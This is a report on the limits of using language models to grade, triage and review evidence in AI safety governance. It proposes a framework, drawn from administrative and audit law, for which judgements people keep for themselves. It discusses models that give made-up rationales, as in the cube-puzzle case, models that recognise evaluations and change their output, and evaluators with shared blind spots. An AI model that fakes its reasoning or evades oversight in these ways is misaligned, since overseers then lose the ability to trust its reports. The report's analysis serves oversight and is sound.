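# Limits on letting language models assist in the safety governance of other AI systems

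## What safety governance involves and where language models now assist

Safety governance is the work of finding out what harm an AI system could do and deciding what to do about it. The companies that build AI systems do most of this work, and outside evaluators and government bodies do some. It leads to decisions to train a system further, release it, restrict what it does or who may use it, or withdraw it. Many of these systems are language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models now also help with the work itself by holding test conversations, grading answers, summarising records and commenting on drafts of safety reports. In this report, "assistant" means a model that helps in this way, and "target model" means the system whose safety people are judging.

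A decision to release a model depends on many facts, and one can ask who or what established each of them. For example, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, reviewed 141,006 runs of its models and reported three security incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US congressman Greg Casar asked which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. To affirm that, Anthropic would have to know how often its search misses an incident, which depends on who or what read the runs.

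### From a transcript to a decision

Safety governance starts with transcripts of what a model wrote and did, test scores, and incident logs. A grader labels these records, analysts work out what the labels mean, writers use that interpretation to write an argument about risk, and someone makes a decision based on the argument. One finding about Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, went through all these steps.

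During training, Anthropic's Opus 5 received a visual puzzle about folding a cube. In its reasoning, the text a model writes out before it answers, it guessed B because B is the usual answer to puzzles of this type. It then gave the user a geometrical explanation that it had never worked out. The transcript is the raw evidence, and grading it means labelling it, for example as a misleading answer. Interpreting it is harder, because that requires knowing whether the model does this regularly and whether it would do it again with a user who depended on the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes overconfident answers of this sort as the clearest concerning pattern in the training data, and reports that most cases involved mathematics. The same document, which covers many other findings, puts the overall risk from misalignment (behaviour that the developer did not intend)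 at "very low", and Anthropic released the model.

Each step leaves out detail, so someone who reads only "very low" doesn't learn about the cube puzzle, and even someone who reads the puzzle can't tell how many more there were. Every conclusion the decision rests on is a governance judgement, from "this transcript shows deception" to "this model may be released", and a mistake in a small judgement can carry over unnoticed into a large one.

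Large safety judgements also change when new evidence comes in. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. Anthropic (2026) explained on its Transparency Hub, a public page that summarises its safety tests, that recently disclosed incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the written argument that a system is safe from the evidence behind it. Outsiders easily confuse the two. In a safety case, a format already used in nuclear power and aviation, a developer argues step by step that a system is safe enough for a particular use and backs the argument with evidence. Test results alone do not qualify, because the developer must also explain why they suffice. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise.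 The developer produces the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and someone else, such as a board or a regulator, makes the decision. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work and that critics say they give false assurance, though most practitioners think they are effective.

### Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Developers publish three other kinds of document that serve some of the same purposes as safety cases. They have not settled on safety cases as a standard form.

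A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on the idea. Anthropic's current version is *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). One of its thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body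 that appoints some of the company's directors.

Applying thresholds of this kind requires judgement, and more of it as models improve. In a February 2026 note on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its capability and safety tests. The developer's own staff write it, mostly from tests they ran themselves. Outsiders can review the card without reviewing the model. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre at the Norwegian institute Simula, compares a 2026 Anthropic card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses the transparency and verifiability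 of the reporting, not the models themselves.

A risk report is broader, and sets out a developer's argument and evidence about how much risk its models pose together. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. The company's experts draft it, and other staff look for gaps and weak methods. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. They inform the board and the Trust afterwards, and need their approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

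Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close in form to a safety case. Its chapter on misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims. One sub-claim is that severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". If that assessment resembled the one for Opus 5, a good part of it consisted of transcripts that other models had graded. A reader has to go through two documents to find out who established the claim.

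Outside review of these reports is still patchy. Anthropic's framework requires it only when a report covers models past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand a review in other cases, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it had not done so. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, nevertheless examined the section on automated research in the February 2026 report and published two reviews, one of the text it received and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions.

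The decisions that result from this process have taken several forms in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company resumed most of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but kept some high-risk training environments paused until staff could review them by hand. The company also had no plan to release an internal system known as Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, held back a new model for six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Whether that progress is satisfactory is a governance judgement for which a named person, Amodei, is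 accountable.

### Where assistants already work

Language models assist most in the early steps. To test whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 misleads its users, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight behaviours, including lying, flattery and claiming to have finished a task that was not done. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, on seven of the eight. The two models were about level on the eighth, evasiveness, which covers avoiding questions about sensitive political or social subjects and giving overly guarded answers.

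An evaluator model tests, grades or reviews a target model, and the result here came from one. The company cautions that the scores are most useful for comparing models, because the evaluator scored every behaviour in every session, including sessions where the behaviour was unlikely to come up. Readers can use the scores to tell that Sonnet 5.5 misleads less than Sonnet 5, but not how often it misleads. A consistent bias in the evaluator also does little harm to a comparison if it affects both models in the same way.

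According to the same page, a Claude model also graded answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests, each pair made up of the same request from opposite political sides. In tests of election questions, a model following instructions from the company's policy experts played the user and tried over several messages to talk Claude Haiku 5.5 into breaking the rules.

Anthropic used a more elaborate setup for Opus 5. It ran about 3,200 sessions per model in which an investigator model probed the target in a made-up scenario. The investigator could set the target's instructions, invent tools and their results, and rewind a conversation to try again. A separate judge model, Mythos 5, then scored the target on several dozen dimensions. The investigators were a variant of the older Opus 4.8 and a model from Anthropic's Mythos line. People had written most of the roughly 1,600 scenario descriptions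 beforehand.

The cube puzzle came from a different exercise, in which tools running on Opus 4.8 summarised about 1.5 million training episodes, then summarised the summaries, and flagged behaviours that were either common or rare but notable. Staff read the results along with underlying transcripts. Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. Across the whole assessment, experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves. So people saw the puzzle, but the impression that such cases were common came largely from a model's summaries.

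Language models are also starting to assist with the later steps. Anthropic, for example, has had a model comment on the near-final draft of a system card's alignment section. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations.

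### The case for using them

The plainest argument for using a model to read transcripts is volume. If a person needs five minutes per transcript, the 4,100 sessions would take about 340 hours, or eight to nine working weeks, which a small team could manage. At the same rate, one and a half million training episodes would take 125,000 hours, more than sixty years of full-time work. For training records, the realistic alternative to using a model is to have people read a small sample. For a test of a few thousand sessions, a developer could have people read everything, and uses a model because it is cheaper and quicker.

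Speed matters because releases come close together, and a result that arrives after a release cannot inform it. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September, and Haiku 5.5 in October, and it generally tests several versions of a model during training.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes a more general case in *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*. The essay is undated, but its examples suggest late 2024. It cites "at least one documented case" of language models helping to find security flaws in real code. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues were reporting that new models had raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

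Brundage notes that AI already helps with safety governance. Companies used models to watch for abuse and to give feedback during training, and OpenAI's security teams had used ChatGPT to sort and translate material from disinformation campaigns. Such use has grown since. This proves that companies find the practice worth paying for, but not that the models' judgements are right.

The more interesting reason is that training a model costs much more than running it, so by the time a developer has trained a new model, it can have very many copies of older ones ready to check it for signs of danger. A developer can also put one question to an existing model thousands or millions of times. The Opus 5 audit is a modest version of this idea. Brundage acknowledges that the same difference in cost lets someone run an unsafe model at large scale once it exists, and that the defence works only if a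 sizeable share of the world's computing power goes to it. A further weakness is that if a model cannot recognise some kind of deception, a million readings by that model may all miss it.

Brundage also expects AI to improve human decisions. A mediator model could see confidential information from two negotiating parties and propose a compromise, an AI adviser could counter groupthink, and officials could use simulations to test their assumptions about how events will unfold. Brundage calls these uses "quite speculative", and they are the least supported part of the argument.

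Brundage does not know how much AI can help, commits only to "more than zero", and warns that people easily overstate the idea that AI will solve the problems it causes. Some remedies are physical, so better vaccines, for example, do little against a fast outbreak if nobody can distribute them in time. All this is a good reason to try assistants, but not to accept any particular judgement from one, since that depends on matters such as whether a person can check the answer.

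### Automation bias and the closed loop

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. For example, a safety researcher might mark a transcript as harmless without opening it because the evaluator model did not flag it.

In an AI-evaluates-AI loop, models judge models without any independent check. This would happen if one model wrote the test scenarios, another graded the results, a third reviewed the report, and nobody compared any of it with evidence that people had gathered themselves.

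People wrote most of the scenarios in Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 and read some of the transcripts, and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. But people did only a small share of the reading, and Bengio and colleagues warn that as developers hand oversight to AI, the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. In its framework, Anthropic plans for a worse case, in which models that can automate AI research might produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and also be good at manipulating evidence. Analysts would then have to treat much of the key evidence as suspect.

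Researchers have run few experiments on how AI safety staff supervise such tools. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, clinicians and financial auditors. They too review a machine's output under time pressure and answer for the result, so their habits are probably a fair guide to when attention lapses. They are a poorer guide to how often anyone discovers the lapse, because these professions often have ways to check a judgment. An auditor can ask a bank to confirm a balance, and a doctor often eventually learns what the patient had, but a researcher judging whether a model meant to deceive may have no outside source to confirm the answer.

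## Deciding which judgements an assistant may support

An assistant can do nearly all the work in a safety assessment while people make every decision, but it can also determine the outcome through one small task, such as choosing which transcripts people read. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, found that participants judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should have authority over consequential decisions. Developers can make the same separation by listing the governance judgements in an assessment and deciding what the assistant may do for each one. It is best to do this before the results come in, because afterwards everyone knows which answer would be convenient.

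In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained an agent that answers customers' email and pays their bills, and must decide whether to release it. Its staff have records of 20,000 test sessions and use an older model from the same company as an assistant to help read them. The judgements they need to make range from "the agent paid this bill without permission" to "we can release it". The developer can choose one of three arrangements for each judgement. If a judgement is delegable with sampling, the assistant's answers stand and people check a sample of them. If it is support only, the assistant supplies material and a person makes the judgement every time. If it is reserved, a named person makes the judgement and gives the reasons, and the assistant does not recommend an answer.

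### Five questions

Five questions help to sort the judgements:

1. Can a person check the answer for much less than it cost to produce?
2. How bad is an error, and can anyone undo it?
3. Does the answer turn on values, or on how much risk is acceptable?
4. Does the assistant or its maker have a stake in the answer?
5. Who must be able to give reasons for it?

If the assistant reports that the agent paid an electricity bill without permission in session 4,112, a person can open that session and check within minutes. If it reports that the remaining sessions contain nothing of the kind, a person can confirm this only by reading them all. A decision to release the agent rests mostly on this second kind of report, which is harder to check. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) makes a similar point about capability tests, which can show that a model is able to do something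 but cannot prove that it is unable. Reading a random sample of the unflagged sessions gives some idea of how much the assistant misses. Where even that is impossible, the assistant may be the wrong tool. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) proposes that a model might not suit a government agency's task if officials have no practicable way to tell whether its output is accurate.

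The harm an error would cause mostly determines how much checking is worthwhile. A false alarm about one session wastes a few minutes. An unauthorised payment costs a customer money, which the developer can refund, but nobody can take back a private letter that the agent has sent to a stranger. Similarly, a developer can reverse the release of an agent that runs on its own servers, but not the release of a model that the public has already downloaded.

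Deciding whether a result is good enough requires a value judgement. If staff confirm 12 unauthorised payments in the 20,000 sessions, the tests resemble real use, and customers use the agent a million times a month, it would make about 600 such payments a month. An assistant can do this arithmetic, but the arithmetic doesn't settle whether 600 is acceptable, or whether the convenience to everyone else makes up for it. Technical settings can also involve value judgements. For example, someone who instructs the evaluator to ignore payments under five dollars has decided that small losses don't count.

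A company that uses one of its own models to judge another, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, has a stake in the result because it earns money from a release. The evaluator may also favour models that resemble it. The US Supreme Court has dealt with a similar problem. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan contrasted two of the Court's cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry, because their interests often conflicted with those of the others. In 1940 it upheld a law under which private parties only made recommendations, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. By analogy, an assistant whose maker has a stake may propose an answer if someone else is free to reject it. This is only a partial remedy within a company, because the person who can reject the answer usually works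 for the same maker.

The last question is whether someone at the company can explain the decision to release the agent. If the agent empties someone's account, a customer, a journalist or a regulator will ask why it was released. Whoever answers must have understood the reasons when the decision was made. Replying that "the evaluator gave it a low risk score" gives the source of the judgement without explaining why it was right.

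Some answers should settle the matter on their own rather than count towards a score. A judgement should be reserved for people if it depends on how much risk is acceptable, or if a particular person will have to justify it, even if it is easy to check. If the assistant or its maker has a stake in the judgement, the assistant should only support it, unless people can check its answers against something the maker does not control, such as a bank record of a payment. For the remaining judgements, the choice between delegation and support depends on how hard the answers are to check, and the size of the sample people check depends on how much harm an error would do.

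This is stricter than the test Orbea and Froude propose in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI* for courts reviewing an agency's use of AI. Judges would consider how many value choices the agency's task involves, when in the process and for what purpose the agency used AI, and whether the subject affects rights or safety, with no single factor being decisive. That flexibility suits a judge, who looks back at one case with the full record. A developer sorting tasks in advance, under pressure to release, could use it to justify relying on an assistant for a value judgement because the output is easy to check.

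### A case in which officials skipped the questions

In spring 2025, two staff members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, set out to cancel grants already awarded by the National Endowment for the Humanities. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the grants and asked of each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. It answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes.

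McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, ruled the cancellations unlawful. Fox had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with ratings by the endowment's staff and named about 1,477 grants. The government could not identify a single grant that Fox had spared because he read ChatGPT's rationale and disagreed with it. The letters to grantees carried the signature of the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who had not typed it and did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. When he was shown some of the rationales under oath, he agreed that they did not make sense.

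The errors were easy to find, since anyone could read a description and its rationale in a minute. On 1 April, the day before most of the cancellations, McDonald wrote to Fox that a project should keep its funding if the rationale showed no link to DEI. Fox and the other DOGE employee, Nate Cavanaugh, rejected this advice, and McMahon found no evidence that either had seriously checked whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense. Fox's prompt also left ChatGPT to decide what counts as DEI and whether it is a reason to cancel a grant, which are questions of value. The man whose name was on the letters could not have defended the cancellations, and they were hard to undo because some scholars had already taken leave from their jobs to do the funded work.

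Government lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination in the classifications. McMahon rejected this because officials had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers as their own. The ruling rests on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority over the grants, so it sets no general rule for using language models. Its reasoning about responsibility still applies well to a safety team, which also chooses its evaluator and writes the instructions.

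A small procedural rule can turn what is officially support into delegation. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, officials at the US housing department used an AI tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of regulations. They treated its recommendations as presumptively correct, and employees had to justify themselves in writing only if they disagreed. But a high rate of agreement does not by itself prove there is a problem. Before 2025, the humanities endowment's chairs had followed its advisory council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time, but experts had read those proposals first.

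### Caputo's argument from administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for rules of delegation in American administrative law, which governs what government agencies may do and how courts review it. Congress creates agencies to handle subjects it lacks the expertise to handle itself. An agency then knows more than the legislators and judges who oversee it, and it may drift from its purpose, for example because the industry it regulates gains influence over it. Administrative law has working rules for overseers who face these two problems. People who hand governance work to a capable AI system face the same problems, since they may be unable to follow its reasoning and its aims may differ from theirs.

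When Congress delegates power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle". The Supreme Court restated this rule in *Consumers' Research*, saying that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to raise "sufficient" money for telephone and internet subsidies, and the Court read that word as both a floor and a ceiling, because the law also said whom the subsidies should serve and what kinds of service qualified. An instruction to an assistant can meet the same standard if a reader can tell when the assistant has gone beyond it or fallen short. "Look for anything worrying" and Fox's question about DEI would both fail, but "Flag every session in which the agent spent money without the user's permission, and quote the line" would pass.

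Under the major questions doctrine, courts also require Congress to grant powers of great significance explicitly, not through a vague clause. Caputo suggests that AI governance may need a similar list of matters, such as critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI, which people design themselves or leave to AI only under close instruction and oversight. In practice, broad instructions do not imply large powers, so a request to get an agent ready for release is not permission to relax a test that the agent keeps failing.

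Judges often cannot tell whether an agency's technical conclusion is right, but they can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave reasons. This is called hard look review. In the 1983 case that Caputo cites for it, the government had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, an omission the justices could notice without engineering expertise. Similarly, an executive who cannot judge a statistical method can ask why a report discusses only one explanation for a result. Caputo would require AI systems to give reasons and follow a set procedure, as agencies must.

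The reasons must also be the ones on which the agency acted. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1947), the Supreme Court repeated that a court must judge such a decision only by the grounds the agency itself invoked, so the agency's lawyers cannot defend it later with a better argument. Officials also may not conceal their real motive by giving a more acceptable one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. Courthouse News quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as saying that administrative law exists to secure "genuine justifications for important decisions".

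This rule matters for assistants because a language model can write a plausible argument for almost any decision in seconds. If an executive decides first and then asks an assistant for the rationale, the document looks the same as one in which the reasons came first. A dated note of the executive's own reasons, written before the assistant drafts anything, lets readers tell the two apart. Even in law, the rule has critics, and *Chenery Unmasked* argues that it is too categorical because relying on a later reason is sometimes sensible. That seems right for safety too, as long as the developer says that the argument is new and makes the decision again on that basis.

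Agencies must also normally let the public participate before they issue a binding rule, by publishing a proposal, taking comments from anyone who wishes to write, and explaining their final choice. Caputo values this because affected people know things that officials do not and because it makes the result more legitimate. He would require AI systems that make governance decisions to consider human input and respond to it. The process works less well in practice. Comments can run into the millions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. A post on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law, describes agencies that all but finish a rule before they ask for comments and hire contractors to read and summarise what arrives, so agencies delegated the reading long before language models existed. The useful part of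 the idea for the bill-paying agent is to ask some customers which mistakes they would mind most, because test logs don't contain that information.

Caputo's final lesson is that relying on others' expertise is often sensible. Congress would have to stop being a legislature to do the work of its agencies. Caputo expects AI governance to need AI for similar reasons.

Caputo applies these lessons to three examples. The first is setting the thresholds at which a developer must run a comprehensive evaluation of a system's risks. An AI could do the research and work out the technical details under clear guidance, though the decision to accept or reject its proposal "might still need to rest with an accountable human". This seems to conflict with the suggestion that critical risk thresholds may need human designers, but the two are consistent if a trigger for more testing is treated differently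 from a limit on acceptable danger. A limit set too high permits the harm it should prevent, which is more serious than the money wasted on extra testing when a trigger is set slightly too low.

Another example is red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company has a limited number of red-teamers, and an AI might be better than the company's managers at working out where the risks are. Caputo would let the AI allocate red-teamers, with explanations for its choices and human approval for very large shifts. But ten shifts of five percentage points can move half the red-teamers without any single shift looking large, so approval should depend on the total change since a person last reviewed the allocation. The AI's stake in the outcome matters here too, because an AI from the company under test might send red-teamers away from weaknesses that it shares with the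 target.

The remaining example is computing power. ChatGPT already uses a software router to decide how much computation each request receives. Caputo argues that if access to computation becomes essential to modern life, companies or governments may have to adopt rules for distributing it, and users might have enforceable rights to it. The comparison is with agencies, which must follow fair procedures when they hand out essential benefits. In this example, the protection would come from rules that users could invoke against whoever limits their access, rather than from a person with the final say.

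### How far the analogy holds

Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and says that administrative law fits AI governance badly in many places. One mismatch is that agencies consist of people. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out that legal scholars writing about court review of agencies have assumed human decision-makers. In the humanities case, lawyers could put Fox and McDonald under oath and learn what each had known, but nobody could do that with ChatGPT. McMahon could only suggest that ChatGPT might have supplied the rationales its user seemed to want.

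People can also lose their jobs, and this has recently become easier at the top of American agencies. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that Congress may not limit the president to removing members of the Federal Trade Commission "for cause". A developer can stop using a model, but the model has no salary or reputation to lose, and its successor may make the same mistakes. The people who chose the model and relied on it therefore have to be the ones who risk dismissal.

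A more serious difficulty is that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. A court reviewing an agency would call Opus 5's explanation of the cube puzzle a rationale made up after the fact. Stated reasons are therefore a weaker safeguard when they come from a model. An evaluator's explanation helps a person see where to look, but it is weak evidence of how the evaluator reached its grade.

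American law has also moved against trusting expert agencies. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. This makes it harder to argue that the law has found a stable balance that AI governance could copy. The intelligible principle test nevertheless survived in 2025. According to another post on Notice & Comment, this was probably because the end of *Chevron* deference and the major questions doctrine had already met the justices' concerns about excessive delegation. A sensible counterpart to ending *Chevron* deference is that an AI assistant should not decide how far its own authority extends when its instructions are unclear.

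Caputo (2026) answers several of these objections in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. People also explain themselves badly. Psychologists have found that they often cannot say what influenced their judgements, and officials learn to write documents that survive review. Researchers can examine a neural network's internal activity in a way they cannot examine an official's thinking, and they can test whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour in similar cases. For example, an analyst could give the evaluator the same transcript 500 times, with a different company's name each time, and see whether the grade changes, which would not work with an official who remembered the case.

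Examining a network's internal activity is still a new method, and Caputo concedes that it gives only limited insight into large models. For behavioural tests, Rost cites evidence that models can recognise an evaluation, with up to 80 percent accuracy, and adjust their output, and argues that full access to a model's weights does not solve this. Repeated tests are most informative about judgements that an assistant makes thousands of times, such as grading, because people can then measure the pattern of errors. They are much less informative about whether to release a particular agent, because that decision has few comparable cases.

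Caputo proposes replacing trust in expertise with "deference to audit". An agency would have to document what its AI system is for, how well it performs, how it has changed and who is responsible for it. If the agency had also tested and monitored the system and obtained independent verification, courts would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Caputo accepts that the proposal fails unless the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems.

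A developer could adopt the same rule internally and delegate a task only to an assistant that has passed a test on it, but it could not provide an independent court to enforce the rule. An agency answers to judges who do not work for it, while the developers' own safety commitments, as Rost describes them, let the companies define safety, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. Rost's ratings are one person's judgement, and the voluntary nature of these commitments may explain their weakness just as well as the models' capability does. Neither caveat changes the fact that the companies assess themselves. Administrative law therefore offers a private company a good way to organise its work, but apart from legal duties of human oversight, it provides nobody to enforce it.

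### The release decision, task by task

In the invented case, the assistant searches old incident reports, then reads the 20,000 sessions and flags 60. Staff read all 60 and a random sample of the rest. The size of the sample depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Staff confirm 12 unauthorised payments, and an analyst reruns the assistant's calculation and gets the same estimate of 600 a month.

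The assistant also finds that nine of the 12 payments were for more than 50 dollars. If the agent had to ask the customer before every payment of that size, three unauthorised payments would remain, or about 150 a month, each for 50 dollars or less. This is useful support because a person can verify it from 12 records and it gives the company an option it had not considered. The assistant has not shown that 150 small unauthorised payments a month are acceptable, or that customers will put up with the extra question.

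Staff use a second model to look for flaws in the draft report, and its output includes the objection that no test involved a bank account shared by two people. Staff confirm this from the list of tests and run some with shared accounts. In one of them, the agent forwards a medical letter to the account holder's former husband. Without this objection, the report would have looked complete, so the company should use the model's criticism to find problems but never count a lack of criticism as approval.

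The executive responsible for the release now has to weigh refundable payments against an irreversible breach of privacy, and the two have no common unit. Suppose the executive releases the agent to 5,000 customers with the payment check but without the ability to forward attachments. The executive should explain in writing why the remaining payments are tolerable, why the breach of privacy was not, and what would make the company withdraw the agent. If the executive had first asked the assistant whether to release the agent and received a fluent yes, it would be hard for anyone, including the executive, to tell whether these reasons were the executive's or the assistant's.

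*Consumers' Research* is a poor model for this last step. The Supreme Court allowed a private company to prepare the figures for the subsidy fund because the Commission keeps the final authority. Yet the resulting charge counts as approved if the Commission does not change it within 14 days. Approval by default may be acceptable for a quarterly charge on telephone companies, but an agent should not be released to the public just because nobody objected in time.

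The table sorts the tasks in this case.

| Task | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search for incidents and documents | Delegable with sampling | A person can open each source, and a few searches by hand show what the assistant misses. |
| Transcript triage | Delegable with sampling | Staff can read every flagged session and a random sample of the rest. |
| Grading | Delegable with sampling for visible acts, support only for intent | A transcript shows whether the agent paid a bill. It may not show whether the agent meant to deceive. |
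| Statistics | Delegable with sampling | An analyst can rerun the calculation. A person still chooses which sessions to count. |
| Test design | Support only | A missing test leaves no trace in the results, and a related model may have the same blind spots. |
| Drafting | Support only | The person who signs must be able to defend each claim without the assistant. |
| Criticism | Support only | Staff can check each objection quickly, but a lack of objections proves little. |
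| Threshold setting | Reserved | A danger limit states how much risk is acceptable. The assistant may research the options. |
| Risk acceptance | Reserved | The answer turns on values, and customers bear most of the harm. |
| Release | Reserved | Some harms are irreversible, the maker profits, and a named person must answer for the decision. |

Some of these placements are debatable. Ascher says language models may be suited to drafting and finding weaknesses, while Orbea and Froude worry much more about drafting than about retrieval and summary. Both views are consistent with classing drafting as "support only", provided the person who signs has worked through the reasoning and not just corrected the prose. A threshold that only triggers more testing could also move from "reserved" to "support only".

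People should decide which judgements an assistant may support, because an assistant would have a conflict of interest in deciding this itself. They should decide again when the assistant changes. Caputo would require an agency to give notice and update its documentation whenever a new version of its AI system materially alters the outcomes or the factors behind them. For a developer, the equivalent is to test a new evaluator on old transcripts before using it for grading, since a more lenient evaluator can make an unchanged agent look safer.

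## Checking the evidence the assistant works from

In the invented release case, the assistant read 20,000 test sessions and flagged 60. If the test software had failed to save the sessions in which the agent crashed, the assistant could have read every remaining record correctly and the company would still have been wrong about how reliable its agent was. Staff need to know that the records are complete and accurate before they rely on an assistant's findings.

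Financial auditors have the same problem. They give an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of serious error or fraud, and they work largely from records the company gives them. Some now use software to examine every transaction in an account. In June 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets, changed two standards to address this use of software. AS 1105 covers audit evidence, and AS 2301 covers how auditors respond to the risk that accounts are wrong. The changes apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, which for most companies means starting with 2026, so it is too early to say whether the changes have improved audits.

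*Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (PCAOB, 2024) uses the term "technology-assisted analysis" for analysing electronic information with technology-based tools. A typical tool compares the quantity on each invoice with the quantity shipped. The PCAOB left questions specific to AI out of the amendments. The amendments carry over well to the records a language model reads and to what people do with its answers, but they barely address the chance that the tool misreads a record. That chance is small for a program that compares two numbers and much larger for a model that judges intent.

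### What counts as evidence

Audit evidence is all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind the audit opinion. It has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, which means relevant and reliable. Its relevance to a conclusion depends on the design and timing of the test. Its reliability depends on what the information is, where it came from and how the auditor obtained it, including whether the company supplied it and whether the company's controls over it work.

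By this standard, the 20,000 sessions could be poor evidence despite their number. They would have little relevance to the release if staff had recorded them before a major change to the agent. They would be unreliable if they showed the payments the agent said it had made rather than the payments the bank actually made. Reading more of the same sessions would not fix either problem. People can easily overlook this when a tool reads all 20,000 sessions, because the evidence seems complete.

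PCAOB inspectors found auditors making this sort of mistake. Some did not properly evaluate whether information from the company was relevant and reliable, and some did not properly evaluate items that their tools had picked out. The Board describes these failures as "instances" and gives no rate, so it is unclear how common they were. Its investor advisers also worried that auditors who used such tools would rely too heavily on information the company produced.

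### Records that someone could have changed

A company often gives its auditor electronic information that it received from someone else, such as bank statements, purchase orders and shipping records. The company could have altered this information before passing it on. A new paragraph of AS 1105, .10A, therefore requires the auditor to find out where the information came from and what the company did with it, including any changes. The auditor must then either test the information for changes or test the controls that are supposed to protect it.

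An auditor can test the information by comparing purchase orders in the company's system with the originals customers sent, or the company's interest rates with those from the US Treasury. Some changes to the information are harmless. The PCAOB contrasts converting European dates to the American format with deleting or altering customers' details or transaction amounts.

Audit firms found the second step unclear. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which represents them, wrote that discussions with the regulator's staff were not enough and that the paragraph needed clarification (CAQ, 2025). Two months later, the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) relaxed the requirement. Auditors may now skip the separate testing if they conclude there is "no more than a remote possibility" that changes have made the information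 unreliable. They must base this conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information and the results of their other work, so they still have to find out where the information came from.

A safety team would rarely have good reason to call the possibility remote. For example, Anthropic used filters to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's admission that someone had misconfigured these filters, which then failed for several generations of models "without anyone noticing". After such a failure, a developer should test its other controls rather than assume they work.

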